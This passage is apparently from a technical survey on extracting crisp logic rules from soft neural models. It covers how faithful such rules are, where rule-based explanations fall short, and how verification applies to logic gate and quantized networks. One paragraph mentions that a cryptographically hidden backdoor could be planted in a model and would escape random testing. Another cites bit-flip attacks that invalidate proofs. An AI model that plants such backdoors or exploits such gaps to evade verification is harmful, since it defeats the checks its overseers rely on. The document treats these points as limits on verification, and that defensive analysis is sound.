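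Even after cooling, the soft and strict rules in NeuRules can differ because of the weights on their conditions. The final conversion keeps every condition whose weight is above zero. To stop the gradient from vanishing, the soft AND includes a small constant ε that keeps a false condition from forcing the result to zero. If a condition with weight w is false, the AND can still be as high as ε/(w + ε). With ε at 0.001, this limit is 0.01 for a weight of 0.099, but 0.5 for a weight of 0.001 and 0.91 for a weight of 0.0001. A condition with a tiny weight therefore hardly affects the soft rule but counts fully in the strict one. The two versions match only if every weight is either zero or well above ε.

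This constant also makes the training work. When Xu and colleagues removed it, the F1 score fell on every dataset, by 0.35 on average. They also plot the difference between the soft and strict rules, which shrinks as the temperature falls. The plot covers individual rules, so it doesn't give an accuracy gap or a disagreement rate for whole lists.

With a limit of ten rules, NeuRules averaged an F1 score of 0.79 on 22 two-class datasets, compared with 0.75 for RRL. Learning the order of the rules raised the score by 0.05, and learning the bounds raised it by 0.03 to 0.04. The user still has to set the number of rules in advance and choose a cooling schedule.

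### Learned conditions in R2N

R2N learns an OR of ANDs. Its conditions can compare a weighted sum of several measurements with a number, as in "0.4x₁ + x₃ > 1". A sigmoid with a temperature produces both the conditions' truth values and the weights that select conditions. Training multiplies the temperature by 0.995 after every pass through the data, so a temperature of 1 would take about 1,840 passes to reach 0.0001.

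Kusters and colleagues prove that the network and the extracted rules agree if all the weights and conditions are exactly 0 or 1. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold during training, but report that the difference was negligible at a temperature of 0.0001. At that temperature, a learned number of 0.001 gives a weight of 0.99995, so only numbers extremely close to zero give weights that aren't close to 0 or 1.

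Deleting small coefficients from the conditions introduces another approximation. A penalty makes most of the unneeded coefficients small but not exactly zero, so Kusters and colleagues delete any coefficient below 2.5% of the largest one in the same condition. For example, "x₃ + 0.02x₀ > 0.9" becomes "x₃ > 0.9". If both measurements are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two conditions disagree on 1% of inputs. Cooling cannot remove this difference because the deletion changes the condition's boundary.

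The rules can be short. On five artificial problems with known rules, R2N was at least 99% accurate with two to four ANDs. The table shows its results on four real datasets, alongside those of RIPPER, a well-known rule learner from 1995. The size columns give the number of ANDs and the average number of conditions per AND.

| Dataset | R2N accuracy | R2N size | RIPPER accuracy | RIPPER size | Neural network accuracy |
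|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 86% | 6 × 3.3 | 82% | 27 × 6.0 | 87% |
| Heloc | 72% | 3 × 2.0 | 70% | 12 × 5.2 | 71% |
| Adult | 83% | 2 × 3.5 | 82% | 20 × 4.7 | 84% |
| House | 86% | 5 × 2.2 | 82% | 41 × 7.0 | 89% |

These counts make R2N look somewhat simpler than it is, because one of its conditions can involve many measurements. Training was also long, at 250,000 passes, and Kusters and colleagues restarted from new random weights every 10,000 passes to avoid getting stuck.

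### Penalties for undecided weights

*ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) learns relational rules like those of ∂ILP, but without templates. For each candidate condition in a rule, a softmax divides the weight among including it, including its negation and leaving it out. An entropy penalty pushes one of the three shares towards 1.

A second, optional penalty acts on how often a variable appears in the rule. If M is the expected number of conditions that mention the variable, the penalty is

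½(1 − cos 2πM)

which is 0 when M is a whole number and 1 when it is halfway between two. A whole number doesn't guarantee crisp choices, however. Two conditions that mention the variable, each included with a share of 0.5, give M = 1 and no penalty at all. The entropy penalty has to settle them. Sharifi and colleagues warn that the whole-number penalty can make training unstable, and give it a maximum weight of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the entropy penalty.

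Some choices can still be undecided at the end of training, so extraction picks the option with the largest share only if the entropy of the shares is below a cut-off. Otherwise it leaves the condition out. For example, shares of 0.6 for including a condition, 0.1 for negating it and 0.3 for leaving it out have an entropy of about 0.90, so the rule includes the condition with a cut-off of 1.0 but not with one of 0.8. Sharifi and colleagues list this dependence on thresholds as a limitation.

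ANDRE's formula for AND is close to a minimum, but it lacks the minimum's guarantee about rounding. It takes a weighted average of the conditions' values, strongly favouring the smallest. For ten conditions at 0.6 and one at 0.49, the minimum is 0.49, which rounds to false, but the average at the paper's setting is 0.55, which rounds to true. The formula still seems much better than multiplication for soft inputs, since average accuracy on artificial data with such inputs fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when Sharifi and colleagues switched to products.

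ANDRE solved all ten of the small relational tasks it was tested on. On data with soft inputs and between 5% and 45% of the labels flipped, it recovered 9 of 14 target rules, and its average accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.75 on the three groups of tests. These results measure success at finding the rules, not how far a trained model is from the rules extracted from it.

### Decision trees that control something

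Decision trees used as policies can also be trained soft or crisp. A crisp tree applies one test at each node and follows one branch. A soft tree follows both branches, weights them by how clear the test result is, and takes the weighted average of the actions at the leaves. *Hardening* a soft tree after training makes it follow only the branch with the larger weight at each node.

Suppose a heating controller tests only whether the room is below 20 degrees, and its two actions are full power and off. If the soft tree uses a sigmoid with a width of one degree, it runs the heater at 62% power when the room is at 19.5 degrees and at 38% when the room is at 20.5. A room that needs 40% power to stay warm settles at about 20.4 degrees. The hardened tree has no 40% setting, so it keeps switching between full power below 20 degrees and off above.

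A crisp tree could hold the temperature steady if it had a third branch with an action of 40%. Soft training creates no pressure to learn that action, because blending the other two already produces it. If the tree is crisp throughout training, switching between those two actions hurts its performance, which creates pressure to learn the third branch.

A soft question can also combine measurements, such as a pole's angle and its speed. If hardening keeps only the measurement with the largest weight to make the question readable, the policy loses the information in the others. A few changed actions can trap an agent, as with the taxi, so comparing total reward before and after hardening is more informative than measuring the share of situations in which the two trees choose the same action.

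Training a crisp tree directly removes this loss but biases the gradient. The tree may also need more branches to do what the soft tree did by blending.

### Exact rules can still be long or wrong

When a crisp model makes all the predictions, its errors are visible, but they can still be common. RRL's F1 score on the Dota 2 data was only 60%, but none of the 14 other models did better, so a higher score may not be possible with this data.

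Rule length depends partly on the rule language. For example, a rule that requires at least one condition from each of ten pairs has 20 conditions when written as an AND of ORs, but it needs 1,024 ANDs of ten conditions each when written as an OR of ANDs, the only form R2N allows. RRL can learn either form because its logical layers contain both AND and OR nodes.

Keeping a model small enough to read may also reduce its accuracy. On the Magic data, RRL had an F1 score of 86% when Wang and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 nodes in a logical layer, and 72% when Xu and colleagues limited it to ten rules. Both scores are for crisp rules, so discretization did not cause the difference. The size limit may not account for all of it, because the two groups averaged F1 differently and tuned the models separately.

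## What the extracted rules can and cannot explain

In many systems, the soft model still makes the predictions after extraction, and people see the rules alongside those predictions as an explanation. A rule can then look sensible, and even give the right answer, without being the reason for the model's prediction.

### A diagnosis with the wrong reason

Wang and colleagues, who studied rule extraction from DRUM, give the example of a model that suggests diagnoses. Alice has a fever, which can indicate flu or tuberculosis. She has also been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. Suppose its predictions all follow one rule, which requires both a symptom of the disease and contact with someone who has it:

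diagnose(X, D) ← has_symptom(X, S), indicates(S, D), contact(X, Y), diagnose(Y, D)

If extraction misses this rule, the rule set is incomplete, and Alice's doctor sees a diagnosis without an explanation. This could happen often, since the extracted Datalog rules recovered less than 7% of DRUM's predictions on knowledge graphs.

Extraction might instead return only the first half of the rule, under which a patient has a disease if they have one of its symptoms. This shorter rule is unsound because it also derives tuberculosis for Alice, which the model did not predict.

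The shorter rule derives flu for Alice, so checking only that diagnosis would show no difference between the rule and the model. But the doctor would wrongly conclude that the fever was enough. If Bob's diagnosis later turns out to be a mistake, the model's reason for diagnosing Alice disappears too, and a doctor relying on the shorter rule would not know to look at her case again.

### Judging rules by reading them

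Some papers on differentiable rule learning report the soft model's accuracy, print a few rules with high weights and judge those rules by how sensible they look. No one seems to have counted how many papers do this. Wang and colleagues list four papers, including the ones that introduced ∂ILP, Neural-LP and DRUM, that rely on informal claims that the rules "approximate" or "explain" the model.

Surveys can have the same gap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, compare ∂ILP with other rule learners on accuracy, learning time and features such as tolerance of noise. They attribute explainability to the symbolic form of the rules, and don't measure whether a soft model agrees with the rules extracted from it. They give ∂ILP 100% accuracy on the task "edge in either direction", but don't say whether they scored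 the soft model or the extracted program. The two scores can differ widely. When Purgał and colleagues reran ∂ILP on this task, every run gave the correct soft answers, but only 19% produced a correct program.

The students who assessed the rules from DRUM and Neural-LP also judged only whether the rules looked correct. One of Neural-LP's top three rules for *son* was "X is Y's son if X is Y's brother". Sadeghian and colleagues count this as an error, and it is false of families, but it may well describe the model accurately. They explain that Neural-LP gives the rule a high weight because it shares the condition *brother* with the top rule. Someone trying to find out why the model mistakes brothers for sons needs to see this rule.

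If a model counts matches, printing only the rules with the highest weights can also leave out rules that contributed more to a prediction than the printed ones. A rule with a weight of 0.3 and one match adds 0.3 to the score, while a rule with a weight of 0.01 and 40 matches adds 0.4, but the second rule would probably not be printed.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that an explanation can convince people just by being present, even if it is neither truthful nor meaningful.

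### Is it enough to be right most of the time?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that approximate explanations are unsafe in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. An explanation that matched its model perfectly could replace the model, so an explanation of a model that people still need must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it for any of the cases. They therefore can't trust the model either.

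Rudin adds that two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again, and uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could copy most of the predictions using race. It would then be false to tell a defendant that the first model predicted an arrest because of their race. In Rudin's view, the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simpler model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, and concluded from that model that COMPAS depended on race.

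Rudin suggests calling approximations of a trained model "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and using a readable model from the start wherever possible. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

Some differentiable logic systems have crisp rules that match the model exactly, and Rudin's argument then supports using the rules directly. But an exact rule set isn't always readable. Matching Max-Neural-LP exactly can take tens of thousands of rules for a single relation, so a person may want a shorter, approximate list.

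One reply to Rudin is that approximate rules can still expose errors. For example, a user can test the rule that turns brothers into sons by giving the model a brother who is not a son. If the model predicts *son*, the user has found a fault in it, even if the rule set as a whole has low fidelity. A list with no bad rules is much weaker evidence that the model has no faults, especially if the rules cover only a few percent of its predictions.

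We can also report fidelity case by case. Rudin's objection depends on people not knowing when the explanation is wrong, but a computer can run both the soft model and the rules on every patient and withhold the rules when their answers differ. This takes little computation and removes the most obvious errors. It doesn't catch rules that give the model's answer for the wrong reason, like the shorter rule for Alice. To catch those, we also have to change the input. If we delete Alice's contact with Bob, the model stops predicting flu, but the shorter rule still predicts it.

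Some evidence favours explaining opaque models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model scored 0.917 and a readable model trained on the same task scored 0.900 on AUC, the ranking measure used in TT-Sparse's heart disease example. Predictors built from explanations of the opaque model lost little of its performance. The paper says these results lean against Rudin's claim but do not settle it. They concern general-purpose explanation methods, such as fitting a simple model around one case, so they may not apply to extracted logic rules.

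### How well formulas match a network

*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes neural networks that predict from named concepts, such as "has had a stroke", and give a logic formula for each class. These networks can explain their own predictions or those of another model. The paper considers approximate explanations of another model sufficient for some uses, but claims that explanations extracted from networks designed to be interpretable "will perfectly match the classifier predictions".

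Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, measured the match for a network of this kind. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Add up the sizes of the weights leaving each concept, and turn the totals into shares with a softmax.
2. Divide each share by the largest one to get a relevance between 0 and 1, and multiply the concept's value by its relevance before passing it on to the rest of the network.
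3. During training, use an entropy penalty to concentrate the relevance on a few concepts.
4. After training, drop every concept with a relevance below 0.5, and round the values of the others to true or false.
5. Write an AND for each combination of these values for which the network predicts the class.
6. Start with the ANDs that cover the most examples, and join more of them by OR for as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on validation data.

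Step 4 can introduce errors in two ways. A concept with a relevance of 0.4 still reaches the network at 40% of its strength, but it can't appear in the formula. Rounding also merges cases for which the network can give different outputs. For example, the values (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become "false, true".

Step 6 chooses the formula by its accuracy rather than its fidelity, although the formula's purpose is to explain the network. If an AND reproduces one of the network's mistakes, adding it tends to lower the formula's accuracy, so the method is likely to leave it out. Zhou described this conflict between accuracy and fidelity.

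The table also includes ψ networks, an earlier design that relies on heavy pruning:

| Task | Accuracy of the entropy-based network | Fidelity of its formulas | Fidelity of ψ network formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery after intensive care | 79.1% | 79.1% | 51.6% |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5% | 90.9% | 69.7% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.6% | 65.7% |
| Bird species | 93.0% | 99.9% | 77.3% |

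Each fidelity figure is an average over five splits of the data, using test examples the network had not seen. These examples come from the same datasets as the training examples, although Barbiero and colleagues label the figures "out-of-distribution". Fidelity could be lower for patients from another hospital.

A network's high accuracy doesn't show that the formulas extracted from it are faithful to its predictions. The ψ networks were also 99.8% accurate on odd and even digits, but their formulas matched only about two-thirds of their predictions.

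The 99.9% agreement for birds may be less impressive than it looks. If it is an average over one yes-or-no question for each of the 200 species, a formula that always answered "no" would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time. The formulas are clearly better than that, since they identified the species with an average F1 score of 95%. But as with knowledge graphs, the share of the network's "yes" answers that the formulas recover would be more informative than overall agreement.

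On the intensive-care data, one of the formulas predicts that a patient will recover exactly when they have no liver disease, stroke or cancer. The network has 90 inputs, and on average it disagreed with its formula about one patient in five. That is twice the error rate in Rudin's example. A doctor relying on this formula would assume that age doesn't affect the network's prediction, which may be false. Withholding the formula whenever it disagrees with the network would leave about a fifth of the patients without an explanation, perhaps including many of the unusual cases where a doctor most wants one. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that their method is a viable way to deploy explainable models safely, but 79% fidelity doesn't support that conclusion for this task.

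On the intensive-care data, a decision tree was 77.5% accurate and the network 79.1%, a difference close to the margin of error. Replacing the network with the tree would therefore have lost little accuracy on the task where the formulas were least faithful. However, the tree's rules were much harder to read, with about 67 terms compared with 3.5 for the network's formulas. The network had a larger advantage on birds, where the tree scored 81.6%, over 11 points lower.

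Relational rules can do worse. Extracting rules from GLIDR lowered Hits@1 on the Family data by 25 points, so the soft model and the rules must have ranked different people first in at least about a quarter of the queries.

### Different thresholds, different explanations

Suppose a soft model diagnoses flu from fever, cough and contact with a flu patient. It has the same shares as the footpath model, with 0.45 for fever, 0.35 for cough and 0.20 for contact, and it predicts flu when the total is above 0.5. Extraction keeps every condition whose share is above a threshold and joins them by OR. A threshold of 0.4 gives "flu if fever", and a threshold of 0.3 gives "flu if fever or cough". The table applies both rules to 100 patients, with disagreements with the model in bold:

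| Patients | Signs | Soft model | Flu if fever | Flu if fever or cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | all three | flu | flu | flu |
| 4 | cough and contact | flu | **no flu** | flu |
| 3 | fever only | no flu | **flu** | **flu** |
| 4 | cough only | no flu | no flu | **flu** |
| 49 | none | no flu | no flu | no flu |

Each rule disagrees with the model on seven patients, so each has a fidelity of 93%. If the model is right about everyone, each rule's accuracy is also 93%, although the two rules disagree with each other on eight patients. The scores are close because 89 of the patients have either all the signs or none, and any reasonable rule gets those right. The choice of threshold affects only the other patients, and both rules happen to make the same number of errors on them.

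A paper that used the higher threshold could claim that the model diagnoses flu from fever alone, and its scores would be as good as those of a paper that used the lower one. Neither rule describes how the model reaches its diagnosis, since the model needs two of the three signs. Trusting only the conditions that appear at both thresholds wouldn't help, because fever appears at both, yet the model never predicts flu from fever alone. Testing the model on a patient with only a fever would refute both rules.

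Thresholds often lack a principled justification. Evans and Grefenstette call theirs arbitrary, and the usual method for neural DNF models is to try many and keep the one with the best validation score. If several thresholds score almost equally well, slightly different validation data could select a different set of rules.

Barbiero and colleagues trained networks on the democracy data with 12 combinations of temperature and entropy penalty. Average accuracy stayed between 94.1% and 94.9%, while average formula length ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 terms. They also scored how often the same concepts reappeared in the formulas from the five splits of each dataset. The score was 100% for digits but only 46% for democracies and 29% for intensive care. In both experiments they retrained the network each time, so the networks themselves may have relied on different concepts. Varying the extraction threshold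 on a single trained network would be a more direct test.

### What to report

A paper that presents extracted rules as an explanation should state:

- whether the soft model or the rules make the predictions, and which of the two each accuracy figure describes
- the extraction threshold, how the researchers chose it, and whether nearby values give different rules
- the disagreement rate, with separate figures for predictions that only the model makes and predictions that only the rules make
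- which inputs the researchers used to measure the disagreement, and how these compare with the inputs the model will meet in use

For the intensive-care data, part of such a statement could read: "The network makes the predictions. The formula uses only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5, and we chose its conditions for accuracy on validation data. The formula and the network disagree about 21% of patients in unseen parts of the same dataset." Barbiero and colleagues report all of this, but not how many of the 21% are patients for whom only the formula predicts recovery. A doctor would want to know, because if most are, the formula overstates how often the network predicts recovery.

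## What a proof about the rules guarantees

People also extract rules because it is easier to prove things about rules than about weights. For example, someone might prove that a rule set never gives a particular answer. If the soft model still makes the decisions, the proof is useful only if the same claim holds for the soft model.

### "Never" claims and "always" claims

Suppose an office uses a Neural-LP model to control its doors. Door Z unlocks for person X when the model predicts open(X, Z). Training has given these two rules weights of 0.6 and 0.2:

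open(X, Z) ← has_permit(X, P), covers(P, Z)

open(X, Z) ← works_with(X, Y), uses(Y, Z)

Many other rules share the remaining 0.2. The model's threshold β is 0.5, and extraction with γ at 0.5 keeps only the permit rule.

The extracted program never opens a door for someone who has no permit for it, and reading the rule is enough to prove this. But this is false for the model, because it adds up matches. If someone without a permit works with three people who use the door, they score at least 0.6 and the door opens.

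The program also always opens a door for someone with a permit. This claim does hold for the model, because the permit alone brings the score to 0.6 and no other rule can lower it.

When rules are sound, the model predicts every fact they derive, so it always predicts any fact that the rules always derive. When rules are complete, they derive every fact the model predicts, so the model never predicts a fact that they never derive.

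| What someone shows about the rules | The same is true of the model if the rules are |
|---|---|
| They never derive the fact | complete |
| They always derive the fact | sound |
| They derive the fact on at least one dataset | sound |
| They fail to derive the fact on at least one dataset | complete |

The usual extraction from Neural-LP and DRUM, with γ at least as high as β, gives sound but incomplete rules. Most safety claims say that something never happens, such as a door opening without a permit or a program recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. Sound rules can reveal that a model violates such a claim, but because they are incomplete, they can't prove that the model satisfies it. Setting γ to zero makes the rules complete but retains every possible chain rule. With up to three conditions per rule, practically the only "never" claim left to prove is that a door stays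 shut if no path of three steps or fewer links the person to it.

Changing what the model predicts can sometimes turn a "never" claim into an "always" claim. Suppose the model predicts block(X, Z) instead, and a door stays shut whenever the model makes that prediction. The claim "no one with a revoked badge gets in" then becomes "the model always blocks anyone with a revoked badge", which sound rules are enough to establish. This works only if the danger appears in the data as a fact, such as a revoked badge, because Datalog without "not" can't test for something absent, such as a missing permit.

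Claiming that a model predicts X whenever certain facts are present is the same as claiming that a particular Datalog rule is sound for that model. The R-GCNs that Morris and colleagues trained in the standard way had no sound rules, so every such claim about them is false.

Morris and colleagues prove that where soundness does hold, it continues to hold when the model and the rules are run repeatedly, each adding its predictions to its data after every round. After one round, the model has predicted everything the rules have derived. Adding facts never invalidates a conclusion of Datalog rules, so the rules would derive at least as much from the model's facts as from their own. The model predicts all of that, because the rules are sound on every dataset. The same argument, with the roles reversed, shows that completeness also continues to hold.

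Fairness claims usually compare two cases, for instance by requiring the same answer for two people who differ only in gender. These claims need faithful rules to carry over to the model in general. Sound but incomplete rules may refuse both people when the model accepts one, and complete but unsound rules may accept both when the model refuses one.

### What a test without disagreements shows

Even when no one can prove that the rules are complete, a measured rate of disagreement between the rules and the model gives a limited guarantee. If the rules provably satisfy a claim on every input, the model also satisfies it wherever the two agree, so the model violates the claim at most as often as they disagree.

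If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of finding no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 10,000 samples with no disagreement give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.03%. A single disagreement among the 10,000 would raise the bound to about 0.047%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million samples with no disagreement.

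Testing the model directly often gives the same bound without any rules. For example, it is easy to check whether a door opened for a person without a permit. If this never happens in 10,000 random requests, the violation rate is also below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Comparing the model with the rules is more useful when a violation is hard to recognize in a single case. It also helps when there are many claims to establish, because the same comparison covers every claim proved about the rules, including claims thought of later.

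Small rates add up over many decisions. At a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one divergence in 1,000 independent decisions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the rules disagree with the model on 0.03% of decisions, the chance of at least one disagreement is 26% over 1,000 decisions and 95% over 10,000. To keep that chance below 1% over a million decisions, the rate must be no higher than about one in a hundred million, and confirming that rate by sampling would take about 300 million samples without a disagreement. If the decisions aren't independent, the expected number of disagreements stays the same, but they may come in clusters.

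*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies the same formula to proofs that rely on a mathematical model of the world. If that model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

They also write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This inference is weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

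### Inputs that are not a random sample

These bounds apply only to the distribution the test samples came from. Suppose the model and the rules disagree on every request from a contractor and on no others, and contractors make 0.01% of requests. A random test of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of including no contractors. If the office then starts a building project and contractors make 5% of requests, the disagreement rate rises to 5%.

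If no input is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the bound grows by a factor of at most r. If some inputs in use could never have come up in testing, there is no such r and the test gives no bound. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and then drive more aggressively around them. They expect the use of powerful AI to create new situations, so they advise assuming that the inputs will change.

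The rate hardly matters against a burglar, who doesn't choose requests at random and needs only one that works. If staff can edit their own list of colleagues, adding three names would open the door in the example. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect in a model without knowing the trigger. Random testing would almost never find it.

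One way to make a "never" claim hold for every input is to run both the rules and the model, and open the door only when both would open it. The combined system can't open a door that the rules keep shut, so any "never" claim that holds for the rules also holds for the combination, even if the rules are incomplete. But if the rules are sound, the model would also open every door that the rules open, so the combination makes the same decisions as the rules alone.

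### Searching for a disagreement

Unlike sampling, a solver can check every input for a disagreement between the soft model and the rules. This requires writing both as formulas with the same inputs, then having the solver search for an input on which their answers differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the rules match the model on every input the formulas cover, and anything proved about the answers of one on those inputs also holds for the other. If it finds one, that input shows where the extraction went wrong.

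Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), describe verification problems in a form that includes this one:

φ(y₁, …, y_K) ⟹ ψ(f₁(y₁), …, f_K(y_K))

Here f₁ to f_K are networks, y₁ to y_K are their inputs, φ is a condition on the inputs and ψ is a claim about the outputs. In an equivalence check, f₁ is the soft model, f₂ is the crisp one, φ is the condition y₁ = y₂, and ψ is the claim that the two outputs are equal. Giacobbe and colleagues used this form to study single networks and to compare two copies of the same network on different inputs, but they didn't run this equivalence check.

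A "never" claim needs only half of the equivalence check, the search for inputs where the model predicts the fact but the rules don't derive it. The solver could also check directly whether the model ever violates the claim, without using the rules.

Soft models are often hard to encode for a solver. After training, the softmax shares in a logic gate network are fixed numbers, so each neuron computes an expression of the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab. The products build up from layer to layer, which is usually much harder for solvers to handle than true-or-false logic. If a model has only a few yes-or-no inputs, one can try every combination, as with the eight footpaths. Models like Neural-LP accept datasets of any size, so a guarantee for them requires a mathematical proof like the one for max-Neural-LP.

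### Verifying the circuit that runs

If the crisp model makes the decisions, a proof about it applies directly to those decisions. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves claims about logic gate networks after discretization. One is a fairness claim that if the network is sufficiently confident about one person, it must give the same answer for anyone who differs only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity. Confidence is the number of active output gates for the winning class divided by the number for all classes.

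To check the claim for a confidence threshold κ:

1. Write the circuit twice as a Boolean formula, once for each of two imaginary people.
2. Require both people to have valid data, to differ in the sensitive attribute and to be the same in every other respect.
3. Require the network to be more than κ confident about the first person and to put the second in a different class.
4. Ask a satisfiability solver for values that meet all these conditions. If there are none, the claim is true for every possible pair of people.

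They also tested robustness, which requires the same answer when numerical features change slightly and everything else stays the same.

The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. Kresse and colleagues trained them on five datasets about people, with 7 to 16 features each. The solver answered every fairness question in under ten seconds for two example networks, one with 50 gates per layer and one with 300. They then searched for the lowest κ at which each network was fair with respect to gender or ethnicity, with a time limit of eight hours. The search succeeded at every network size on four of the datasets. On German Credit, the dataset with the most features, it generally ran out of time for networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

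Adding output gates made verification much slower, while adding gates to the earlier layers made little difference. More output gates also make the confidence measure finer, since it is a ratio of gate counts.

A proof of this kind does not protect people about whom the network is less confident than κ, and they may be the borderline cases. On an income dataset, when numerical features could move by four or five steps, the lowest safe κ was higher than the confidence of any valid input, so the proof protected no one. Kresse and colleagues checked for this, and others who prove claims with a confidence threshold should do the same.

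These results don't directly show that logic gate networks are easier to verify than ordinary neural networks. Kresse and colleagues didn't experimentally compare their method with the most similar earlier work because they couldn't reproduce its running times. They cite a study of ordinary networks in which a straightforward encoding could verify only one network within three days. Their circuits were mostly at least as accurate as the ordinary networks in the earlier work, so verification didn't seem to require giving up accuracy on these small tasks.

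The 12-layer network that Yousefi and colleagues trained for colour photographs has about 3,400 times as many gates as the largest circuit here. Kresse and colleagues leave complex image tasks to future work. Their proofs don't apply to the soft networks that the circuits came from, even where the accuracy gap between the two is close to zero.

### Proofs that fail after rounding

Quantized networks show how often a proof can fail when the model changes slightly. Engineers quantize a network by rounding its numbers to a few bits so that it can run on cheap hardware. Giacobbe and colleagues trained an 890-neuron network to recognize handwritten digits and rounded its numbers to between 6 and 10 bits. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and no small change in pixel brightness alters the classification.

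An existing verification tool proved the original network robust on 223 of 244 images. The table shows how many of these results were false for the rounded versions, and the median time Giacobbe and colleagues' method took to check a rounded network on one image.

| Bits | Proofs that fail after rounding, out of 223 | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61 | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 16 | 1 hour 29 minutes |
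| 8 | 7 | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 1 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 1 | 8 hours 58 minutes |

The network rounded to 6 bits was only 73% accurate, so most of its 61 failures are probably images that it misclassifies even when no pixels are changed. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal that problem. At 7 and 8 bits the network was still about 92% accurate, so the test would give less warning of failures.

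More bits don't always make an image more robust. Giacobbe and colleagues found images that were robust at 7 bits but not at 9 or 10. Rounding can raise or lower a number. For example, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. A result that depends on this number can cross a decision threshold and then cross back as the precision increases.

Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, and looked for the largest difference in predicted score between two students identical except for gender. The difference was at most 15 points at 10 bits, but 22 points at 6 bits. The average error on test data stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed that the network had become less fair. A proof that gender changes the 10-bit network's prediction by no more than 15 points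 would therefore not hold for the 6-bit network.

Turning soft logic into crisp rules is often a more drastic kind of rounding, because a weight of 0.55 may become 1 and one of 0.45 may become 0. Proofs about a soft model should therefore be at least as fragile when many of its weights are still well between 0 and 1. If training has already pushed nearly all the weights to 0 or 1, fewer proofs should fail.

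Later work looked for faster methods. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) offers three ways to make the solver's formulas more efficient and proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the claim is about individual bits. Computer scientists believe this is harder than verifying a common type of unquantized network, which is NP-complete, so rounding a network doesn't necessarily make it easier to verify. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming, which optimizes over whole numbers subject to linear constraints. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers attackers who change bits in a quantized network, which could invalidate a proof about the original network.

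### Turning trained networks into code that people can check

Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to run only if they come with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest that neural networks should do the learning and ordinary code should do the work afterwards. Their plan has four steps:

1. Discover the knowledge and algorithms that the task requires, usually by training a neural network.
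2. Write a specification of what the code must and must not do. Humans stay in charge of this step, with help from AI.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

They argue that neural networks are powerful because gradients guide their learning, an advantage that ends when training does. After training, ordinary software should be able to do the same job just as efficiently, so they don't expect it to perform worse.

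The code replaces the network, so it doesn't have to be faithful to it. But the extraction has to preserve what the network can do, or developers will have a reason to keep using the network. Among the small logic systems, some logic gate networks lost almost nothing in extraction, while GLIDR lost a lot. General code could avoid some of these losses because it is more expressive than Datalog and can, for example, count matches or add up weights. However, the resulting program might be no easier to understand than the network.

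Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get the code. An AI system could write down its own knowledge, but they worry that this might take human-level general intelligence, in which case the method would arrive only after the systems it is supposed to make safe. Or another AI system could study the network's weights and work out which algorithm they carry out. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) automates this for simple algorithms, which it converts into Python, and calls the result "a modest first step". *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) translated trained networks into random forests (collections of decision trees) and then into logic gates. It notes that translating a network into logic generally reduces accuracy.

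Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader framework, in which a proof uses a safety specification and a model of how the AI system affects the world. The framework allows verified code to replace networks, either throughout a system or only in key modules, but doesn't require it. A network can stay opaque if a verifier can show that its outputs are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly suggest that an opaque system could supply a proof with each action it recommends. Neither approach to opaque systems requires extracting anything from the network, but both depend heavily on the specification and the world model.

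*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also describes proving claims about a simplified version, or *abstraction*, of a network that stays in use. A "never" claim about the abstraction carries over to the network only if the abstraction includes everything the network might do. Verification researchers call such an abstraction "sound", but the corresponding property of extracted rules is called completeness. Extracted rules described as sound support the opposite kind of claim, that the network does do something, so a reader could easily confuse the two meanings.

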